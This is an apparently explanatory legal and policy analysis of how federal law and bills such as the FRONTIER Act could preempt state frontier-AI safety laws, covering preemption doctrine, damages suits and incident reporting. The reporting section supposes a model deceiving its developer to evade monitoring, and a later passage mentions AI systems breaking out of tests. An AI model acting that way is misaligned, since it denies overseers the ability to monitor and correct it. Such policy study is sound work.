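The FTC has a clearer source of authority, because it can act against deceptive business practices in most industries, including AI. In a draft policy statement, the FTC (2026) argued that a company may deceive customers if it distorts a model's answers for undisclosed ideological reasons. A state law that required such distortion would conflict with federal law. The agency's announcement gave as an example Colorado's 2024 act, which the state had replaced seven weeks earlier.

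The law firm Steptoe points out that the statement is guidance, not a rule. Courts have given such statements little weight. In *Wyeth v. Levine*, a 2009 case about drug labels, the Supreme Court refused to defer to the Food and Drug Administration's declaration that its labeling decisions preempted state lawsuits. The digital rights group EFF (2026) told the FTC that the agency could not preempt state AI laws that Congress had left in place.

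The FTC's theory also has a weakness. If the deception comes from hiding why a model gives certain answers, a company could obey both governments by telling its customers that it had adjusted the model to comply with state law. The theory does not apply to SB 53, because that law does not require developers to change a model's answers. SB 53 adds to what the public knows about a model, so a law against deception would be an odd basis for blocking it.

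### Conditions on federal money

The federal government can also try to make funding depend on a state's cooperation. Trump's order aims to do this with a $42 billion broadband program that Congress created in 2021. States with "onerous" AI laws would lose the funds left over after they had paid for new networks. The order also told agencies to consider similar conditions on other grants.

The leading case on conditions attached to federal money is *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), in which the Supreme Court let Congress withhold 5 percent of highway money from states with a drinking age below 21. Under *Dole*, a funding condition must be clear, relate to the purpose of the money, not require states to do anything unconstitutional, and not be so severe that states have no real choice. In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), the Court held that Congress could not threaten states with the loss of all their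 Medicaid money, often more than 10 percent of a state's budget, for refusing to expand the program.

California could not easily call the broadband condition coercive, because its whole share of the program was about $1.9 billion, less than 1 percent of what the state spends in a year. It could more plausibly argue that safety plans for AI models have little to do with laying internet cables, and that states joined the program before anyone mentioned AI.

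Its best argument is that Congress never imposed the condition. During Trump's first term, the Justice Department tried to withhold policing grants from cities that limited their cooperation with immigration officials. Most of the federal appeals courts that considered those conditions ruled that the department had no authority to add them, although one disagreed. The case against an AI condition may be stronger, because in July 2025 the Senate rejected a moratorium that would also have used broadband money to discourage state AI laws. Trump's order seems to be worded with this difficulty in mind, since it applies the condition only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law."

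Even a lawful condition would leave SB 53 in force unless California chose to give it up. The threat could have more effect on a poorer state that has not yet passed an AI law.

### How courts would read a new preemption clause

Congress could avoid most of these obstacles by passing a statute. Courts would then start with the text of its preemption clause, and small differences in wording could matter a great deal. The airline fare cases showed that a clause barring state laws "related to" a subject applies very broadly.

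The word "covering" blocks fewer state laws. A 1970 railroad law lets states regulate a safety issue until there is a federal rule "covering" it. In *CSX Transportation v. Easterwood* (1993), a woman sued after a train killed her husband at a crossing in Georgia. The Supreme Court blocked her claim that the train was going too fast, because federal rules set speed limits for that kind of track. But it allowed her claim that the crossing lacked proper warning devices, because no federal rule had determined what that crossing needed. An AI statute with the same wording would leave state laws in place until a federal agency had regulated the same issue.

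When a statute's wording was unclear, courts long presumed that Congress did not mean to displace state health and safety laws unless it made that purpose clear. The Supreme Court relied on this presumption in *Bates*, the 2005 pesticide case. But in a 2016 case about Puerto Rico's debts, the Court said it does not apply the presumption when a statute has an express preemption clause.

Most lower courts have followed the 2016 ruling, but the Third Circuit kept the presumption for lawsuits over dangerous products. The presumption still has some force in implied preemption cases. State legislators should not rely on it to protect SB 53 from an ambiguous federal statute.

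### Exceptions for "generally applicable" laws

Many proposals to preempt state AI laws would spare "generally applicable" laws, which apply to AI in the same way as to other things. Laws against fraud are an example. SB 53 would not qualify, because it applies only to developers of frontier models.

Negligence law is harder to classify. Everyone has a duty to take reasonable care, so the duty is general. But a jury might decide that reasonable care required a developer to test a model for the ability to design a virus, a duty that would apply almost only to AI developers.

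The Supreme Court has read a similar exception narrowly. The Federal Arbitration Act requires courts to enforce agreements to settle disputes through arbitration instead of in court, but lets states apply rules that govern all contracts. California courts used their general rule against grossly unfair contracts to strike down arbitration clauses that stopped customers from joining class actions. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), the Supreme Court held that federal law preempted this use of the rule because it interfered with arbitration. A judge could similarly decide that a general negligence rule is no longer exempt from preemption when courts use it to dictate how developers build AI.

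Congress could prevent that by saying the exception covers general laws even when a court applies them to the design or testing of an AI model. States might also try to exploit the exception by leaving the term "AI" out of their laws. For example, a state could require a safety plan from every large company whose products could kill 50 people in one incident. Such a law would also cover chemical makers and companies in other industries, which would give legislators a reason not to pass it.

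### Whether Congress can block state laws without regulating AI

A moratorium with no federal rule raises a separate constitutional problem, because Congress can regulate people and companies but cannot give orders to state legislatures. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court applied this principle to strike down a federal provision that barred most states from authorizing sports betting. Congress had restricted which laws those states could pass instead of making sports betting a federal crime.

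The Court explained that a federal provision can preempt state law only if it is best read as regulating private actors. The Airline Deregulation Act meets this test even though its wording addresses states, because the Court read it as giving airlines a federal right to set their own fares and routes, subject only to federal limits.

A challenger would compare an AI moratorium to the betting law, since both forbid states to legislate and put no federal duty on anyone. Fu and Phillips-Robins read the precedents this way. A defender would compare it to the airline law and argue that the moratorium gives developers a federal right to build AI without state interference. The ban on state taxes on internet access, in force since 1998, works in much the same way.

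The defender's argument is plausible, particularly if the bill is worded as a right for developers. But airlines still had a federal regulator after 1978, and the Court has not decided whether freedom from state rules is enough when no federal rules exist. Congress could remove most of the doubt by placing federal duties on developers in the same area, so *Murphy* gives cautious drafters a reason to replace state rules instead of only blocking them.

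### Whether a ban on state "requirements" would block damages suits

Suppose Congress requires large AI developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The statute bars any state "requirement" for AI models that is "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones, but does not mention lawsuits. A criminal then uses one developer's model to shut down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. The patient's family sues the developer for negligence, arguing that it should have tested the model's hacking abilities before releasing it.

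The developer would argue that the statute blocks the suit. *Cipollone* treated the duties that damages claims rest on as state requirements, and both sides in *Durnell* accepted that view for pesticide labels. Federal law does not require the hacking test, so a state-law duty to run it would be an additional requirement. Dechert notes that the *Durnell* majority also pointed to similar clauses in laws on cosmetics, nonprescription drugs and food. A judge could reasonably expect the same words to have the same effect in an AI law.

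The family would answer that *Durnell* depended on the Environmental Protection Agency's approval of a specific label. Under the AI statute, the developer writes its own framework and no agency approves it. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court allowed a suit over a pacemaker part that had reached the market without a full federal safety review. The same preemption clause later blocked a suit over a fully reviewed catheter.

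The developer probably has the better argument if Congress leaves the statute silent. The phrase "in addition to" naturally covers a duty that federal law lacks, and *Lohr* relied partly on a federal regulation that limited preemption to subjects with specific federal requirements. An agency would strengthen the family's case by issuing a similar regulation for AI, but would weaken it by approving individual frameworks or models, because approval would make the case look more like *Durnell*.

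Other claims would be less affected:

| Claim | Developer's reading | Family's reading |
|---|---|---|
| The developer failed to run a test that federal law does not require | Blocked | Allowed |
| The developer broke its own framework, and state law also treats that as negligence | Probably allowed, because the duties match | Allowed |
| The developer lied to the hospital about the model's safety | Probably allowed, because the duty not to lie is not specific to AI | Allowed |
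| The hospital failed to protect its computers | Allowed, because the claim is not about an AI model | Allowed |

Congress could settle the main dispute by defining "requirement." To preserve damages suits, it could limit the term to state statutes, regulations and administrative orders, and expressly exclude duties that courts enforce through damages. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), the Supreme Court allowed a suit over a boat engine without a propeller guard partly because the federal preemption clause barred only a state "law or regulation."

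A definition alone would not be enough, because *Geier* showed that courts can still find a suit impliedly preempted. The statute should state that neither it nor any agency decision under it preempts damages claims, expressly or by implication. It should also specify whether obeying the federal rules is a complete defense or only evidence that the developer was careful.

If Congress wants to block the suits, it can define "requirement" to include duties enforced through damages. It would then have to decide whether injured people should be compensated in some other way. When Congress limited lawsuits against makers of childhood vaccines in 1986, it also created a fund to pay people injured by the vaccines.

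## What the federal AI bills would put in place of state laws

In 2025 the House voted to block nearly all state AI laws for ten years without replacing them. The leading bills in Congress as of December 2026 would create strict federal rules and leave stronger state laws in force. None of the proposals made in between has become law. Several would have overridden the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois, but they differed widely in what they would have put in place of those laws.

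### The ten-year moratorium

The moratorium began as a short provision in the budget bill that the House passed by one vote in May 2025. It would have barred states from enforcing laws regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decisions for ten years. It exempted criminal laws and general laws that treated AI like comparable technology.

Senate rules limit budget bills to provisions that affect spending or revenue, so Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, rewrote the ban as a condition on broadband money. He then agreed with Marsha Blackburn to shorten the ban to five years and exempt some laws on child safety and artists' likenesses. Blackburn abandoned the deal within about a day and proposed removing the provision. The Senate voted 99 to 1 for removal on July 1. That margin overstates the opposition to the ban, because even Cruz voted for removal once the deal had collapsed.

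Republicans tried again that November, hoping to add the ban to the annual defense bill (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). Congress passed the bill in December without a ban on state laws, but with rules on how the military and intelligence agencies use AI (Tech Policy Press, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

### From the June draft to the FRONTIER Act

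Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released their 269-page draft in June 2026. Besides safety rules for frontier developers, it included a voluntary federal testing program and a duty to disclose mass layoffs related to AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Trahan's office said the draft's three-year preemption would displace California's training-data disclosure law and part of its watermarking law, as well as the three frontier laws, Roll Call reported. State attorneys general could have enforced the federal rules.

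The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Bullock called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but thought it would do more harm than good because of its sweeping preemption. The White House had been skeptical of any strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

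On July 23, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the draft's frontier safety rules as a separate bill, H.R. 9925. It has five original cosponsors from both parties (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The bill, titled the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), narrows the draft's preemption to three subjects: disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. It also drops the three-year limit, so the preemption would last unless Congress repealed it.

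The federal duties would depend on a developer's size:

| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents |
| Large | Also had over $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire a yearly auditor |
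| Very large | Also had over $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development in three years | Hire a federally licensed verifier to judge whether its safeguards are adequate |

Some of these duties go further than state law. The state laws reserve their heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so those duties may not apply to a company that spends billions on training before it sells much. The FRONTIER Act would cover such a company. The licensed verifiers would have a harder job than auditors who check whether a developer followed its own plan, because at least every six months they would have to assess whether the plan was good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risks.

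A developer could reject a verifier's recommendations without paying a penalty, but the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A first order could last about 45 days while the developer sought a hearing. The Secretary could then issue a final order for 90 days and renew it. The developer could challenge a final order in court, but a judge could overturn it only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful.

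This would be the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. It would therefore limit the administration's power to improvise as it did in June 2026, when it used export controls against Anthropic's Fable 5.

### What the July bill would leave uncovered

The FRONTIER Act would block some state rules without replacing them. Its main duties apply only to developers that use more than 10^26 operations, but its preemption protects anyone who builds an AI model. Suppose a company trains a biology model with a tenth of that computing power, and the model turns out to be good at designing viruses. The company would have no federal duty to disclose the risk, and no state could require disclosure through a law aimed at AI developers.

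The official in charge, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise the computing threshold but not lower it. This could become a serious weakness if better training methods let developers build dangerous models with less computing power.

Developers might also have no enforceable duty to publish a safety framework for up to a year, because the preemption clause has no delayed start and they would have a year to publish their first federal frameworks. A court could avoid this gap by deciding that the ban on "new" state obligations doesn't cover laws already in force, but Hashim reads the bill as preempting all three frontier laws.

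In other ways, the clause is narrower than it first appears. It doesn't stop a state from banning the release of an unreasonably dangerous model, because such a ban is not a rule about disclosure, audits or incident reports. Developers could still argue that the ban conflicts with the federal power to suspend models. California's whistleblower protections would probably survive too, since they protect employees and don't tell a developer what to report. The bill has no whistleblower protections of its own. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticizes this omission.

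The bill does not say whether people could still sue developers for damages. A claim that a developer should have tested a model's hacking abilities would probably survive, because a company's own testing is not one of the three preempted subjects. A claim that the developer should have warned customers about those abilities would be more likely to be preempted. The bill covers disclosures to any "member of the public, or other person," and after *Cipollone* a court could treat a duty to warn as a state requirement. The injured person could respond that ordinary negligence law falls under the exception for general laws.

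The bill would make it much harder to sue a careless verifier. It protects licensed verifiers from claims over catastrophic harm unless the plaintiff shows willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. That might persuade more firms to enter a new and risky business, but it would leave the government's power to revoke licenses as the main check on poor work.

### The Senate negotiations and Anthropic's draft

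Senate leaders considered a stronger federal rule that would also have overridden state laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) cites a September Reuters report that Cruz, Majority Leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a duty of care, which would have required developers to design their models with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could also have blocked unsafe models. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the tests.

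*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 10 that senators might introduce a bill as early as the following week. They had published no text by September 14. The next day, *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that senators did not expect any of the other Senate proposals to advance, including Bernie Sanders's plan to ban superintelligence.

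Like the FRONTIER Act, the draft that Anthropic circulated in October would override the three frontier laws but leave child safety laws in place. It would also require outside evaluators but let them certify themselves, while the FRONTIER Act would require them to get a federal license. Bullock warned that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

The two proposals differ most on stopping a dangerous model. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary stop a model first and defend the decision later. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge before acting, and the judge would give the department's technical opinion no special weight. The judge would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did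 not tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

Developers have reason to want an independent judge, since officials could misuse a power to block models. But a court case takes time, and a model that can help with a cyberattack could do serious damage in the meantime. States could not step in either, because the draft would bar their legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk.

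The Commerce Department would have no power to set standards for evaluators or for safe models, so only Congress could make the rules stricter. Cigarette warnings have a similar arrangement. States cannot add their own, and the text on packs has not changed since 1984. Hashim still considers the draft's provisions on company security, models escaping containment and automated AI research better than those in the FRONTIER Act.

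### Three bills that leave stronger state laws in place

Trahan announced a revised FRONTIER Act on November 19, according to Targeted News Service. Obernolte has not joined the bill, although Trahan says they are still talking. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3. That week Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. The SAFE AI Act is the only bipartisan proposal of the three, because Maloy is a Republican.

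Hashim and colleagues report that all three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and would set no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Both acts would rely on independent verifiers.

The SAFE AI Act would instead put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release or internal use. Models would have to meet federal safety standards. The government could also limit how fast a developer's models gained new abilities and require human oversight, which in effect would let it ban fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people. Most of these measures would start after 18 months, but the power to order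 an emergency halt would begin almost immediately.

The table compares the proposals in order:

| Proposal | State laws barred | For how long | Federal duty in their place | Could an agency tighten the rules? | Damages suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 moratorium (House version) | Nearly all AI-specific laws | 10 years | None | No | Mostly allowed under general law |
| June 2026 draft | Laws specifically on model development | 3 years | Safety frameworks, audits, incident reports | Yes | Likely disputes over what counts as regulating development |
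| FRONTIER Act, July | Risk disclosure, outside audits, incident reports | No end date | Frameworks, audits, licensed verifiers, incident reports | Partly; it could not cover smaller models | Many probably allowed; failure-to-warn claims uncertain |
| Senate talks, September | State AI laws; scope unsettled | Unsettled | Duty of care | Unsettled | Unsettled |
| Anthropic draft, October | Frontier safety laws; state orders suspending models | Until Congress acts | Outside evaluations | No | State courts could not suspend a model over catastrophic risk |
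| Revised FRONTIER Act | No stronger state laws | — | Independent verification | No binding federal safety standards | Stronger state laws remain |
| MONITOR Act | No stronger state laws | — | Approval before release | Through licensing | Stronger state laws remain |
| SAFE AI Act draft | No stronger state laws | — | Government testing and safety standards | Yes | Adds liability for models' unintended actions |

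The early proposals did not get steadily stronger. Anthropic's draft came after the FRONTIER Act but gave regulators less power, and the July bill narrowed the June draft's preemption while making it permanent.

### What developers would have to report

These differences would affect which incidents a company must report. Suppose a frontier model, outside any test, deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. All three state frontier laws require the developer to report this.

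If hackers copy a model's weights, none of the three laws requires a report unless the theft leads to death or injury. The July FRONTIER Act would require one even if nobody was hurt. The developer would have to tell the Under Secretary within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that the theft had happened. A state attorney general who signed up for these reports would also receive it.

| Proposal | Deception that raises catastrophic risk | Theft of weights with no injury |
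|---|---|---|
| State law today | 15 days in California; 72 hours in New York and Illinois from January 2027 | No report |
| 2025 moratorium | No report for 10 years | No report |
| June 2026 draft | Federal report instead of state ones | Depends on the federal definition |
| FRONTIER Act, July | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Senate talks and Anthropic draft | State duty would probably end; federal duty unclear | Federal duty unclear |
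| Three latest proposals | State deadlines remain, along with any stricter federal duty | Depends on the federal duty |

The July bill would also increase the penalty for failing to report. It allows up to $1 million for each day a violation continues, so filing a report ten days late could cost $10 million. The bill would probably raise the reporting standard in every state, even though it would override state law.

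But it would not do so immediately. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to set up a system for developers to file reports, while the state duties might disappear as soon as the bill became law. Until the new system opened, a developer might have to report only incidents that posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, which would go to law enforcement within 24 hours. Under the bill, neither the states nor the Under Secretary could shorten the 72-hour deadline, though the Under Secretary could ask for more information in the reports.

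New York and Illinois can already accept a federal report if the federal rule is about as strict as theirs. A federal rule could therefore reduce duplicate reporting without preempting state laws, at least in those two states.

### How AI differs from earlier products

AI changes faster than cigarettes, cars and pesticides did, so a rule that stays the same for a decade is more likely to become useless for AI than it was for car seats. Agencies usually have to publish a draft rule and consider public comments before they finish it. In 2009, Congress gave the FDA two years to create picture warnings for cigarettes, and packs still don't carry them. The July bill sets an ambitious schedule for an office that does not exist yet. It would allow 180 days for the first rules on safety frameworks and require yearly reviews after that.

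This difference weakens the case for a fixed federal ceiling. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes independent verifiers, endorsed the FRONTIER Act in a statement published by Capitol Releases, saying that "trying to write the perfect rules and freezing them in place won't work." But states are not always faster. The Illinois audits will start almost 18 months after Governor Pritzker signed the law. The SAFE AI Act has the same delay, which Hashim and colleagues call a very long wait.

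The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) puts the number of companies building frontier models at roughly five and suggests that government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private auditing industry. Having so few companies to oversee makes a strong federal regulator more practical for AI than for data privacy, where the rules cover thousands of businesses. It also weakens the complaint about differing state laws, since five very large companies can afford to follow several of them. The tobacco and car industries were concentrated too, so AI differs from those earlier cases only in degree.

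The state frontier laws are unusually similar. CSIS describes an emerging consensus that developers should write and publish safety frameworks. Congress therefore has less conflict to resolve than it would if one state required what another prohibited. The similarity also makes a federal law less threatening, because Congress could copy the requirements the states share and few people would lose protection at first. The stakes would grow if the state laws diverged. Hashim wrote in October that stronger state laws were imminent, and a permanent federal ceiling would block some of them before anyone could see how they worked.

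The federal government has a better reason to lead on AI than it had on cigarette labels, because some of the relevant security knowledge is classified. An incident report may also describe a weakness that other attackers could use, so sending it to many state offices increases the risk of a leak. These are good reasons for federal testing, emergency powers and secure reporting, but much weaker reasons to stop a state from requiring a public safety plan. They have little to do with whether an injured person should be able to sue.

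The EPA already existed when Congress strengthened pesticide regulation in 1972, but no established agency regulates frontier AI. The center at the Commerce Department that now tests AI models would have to be much larger to judge every major release, and the Institute for Security and Technology warns that a federal testing requirement would be only as strong as the center's capacity. Preempting state laws before a federal agency is ready could leave nobody enforcing the rules.

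When Congress took up car safety in 1966, there was no federal vehicle safety agency either, so it created one and let state standards continue until federal standards took effect in 1968. An AI bill could likewise create an agency and leave state laws in force until federal standards were ready. The country would still eventually get the benefits of a national rule, although a future administration could let the agency weaken after the states had lost their power.

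### What the Democratic majorities could change

Democrats won control of both chambers in November 2026 and will take over in January. Every bill that has not passed by then will expire, and its supporters will have to introduce it again. Cruz will lose his committee chairmanship and Thune will stop being majority leader, so two of the three senators who negotiated the September proposal will no longer control what the Senate considers.

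Congress is now very unlikely to pass a moratorium with no federal rule, at least as a separate bill. Democratic leaders will decide which bills reach a vote, and many Democrats objected even to the June draft, which offered substantial federal rules in exchange for preemption. Republicans could still try to add preemption to a bill that Congress has to pass, as they did in 2025, but they would need Democratic help to get it through either chamber.

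The bills have already moved toward the Democratic position. Trahan's July bill would have overridden state frontier laws, while the version she announced two weeks after the election would leave stronger ones in place. The election result may have encouraged the change but probably does not fully explain it. AI systems had broken out of tests over the summer, public concern had grown, and the SAFE AI Act has a Republican supporter even though it would not override stronger state laws.

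Democrats have not yet agreed on a plan. Ted Lieu, vice chair of the House Democratic Caucus, said the June draft would not work because it left out too many issues, according to 860 AM The Answer's *Proposal to regulate AI development at federal level gets chilly reception*. He promised the Democratic commission would propose its own framework by the end of the year. Covering issues such as jobs and civil rights could win over more Democrats but make a bill harder for Republicans to accept. Trahan has argued that her party should not wait until the 2028 election to act.

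Republicans will still have a lot of influence because Democrats will need some of their votes to overcome a Senate filibuster, and President Trump could veto a bill. He has asked for a light national standard that overrides state laws, so he may demand some preemption in return for his signature. But his administration has ordered frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, and Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect turn the administration's current approach to model releases into law. The two sides may now be closer on what developers should do than on whether states may require more.

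If lawmakers cannot agree on that, the state laws will remain, and those in New York and Illinois will start to take effect on January 1. Companies would have to comply with them while Congress negotiated. Smooth compliance would weaken the argument that a federal rule must come first to prevent chaos, while conflicting state requirements would strengthen it.
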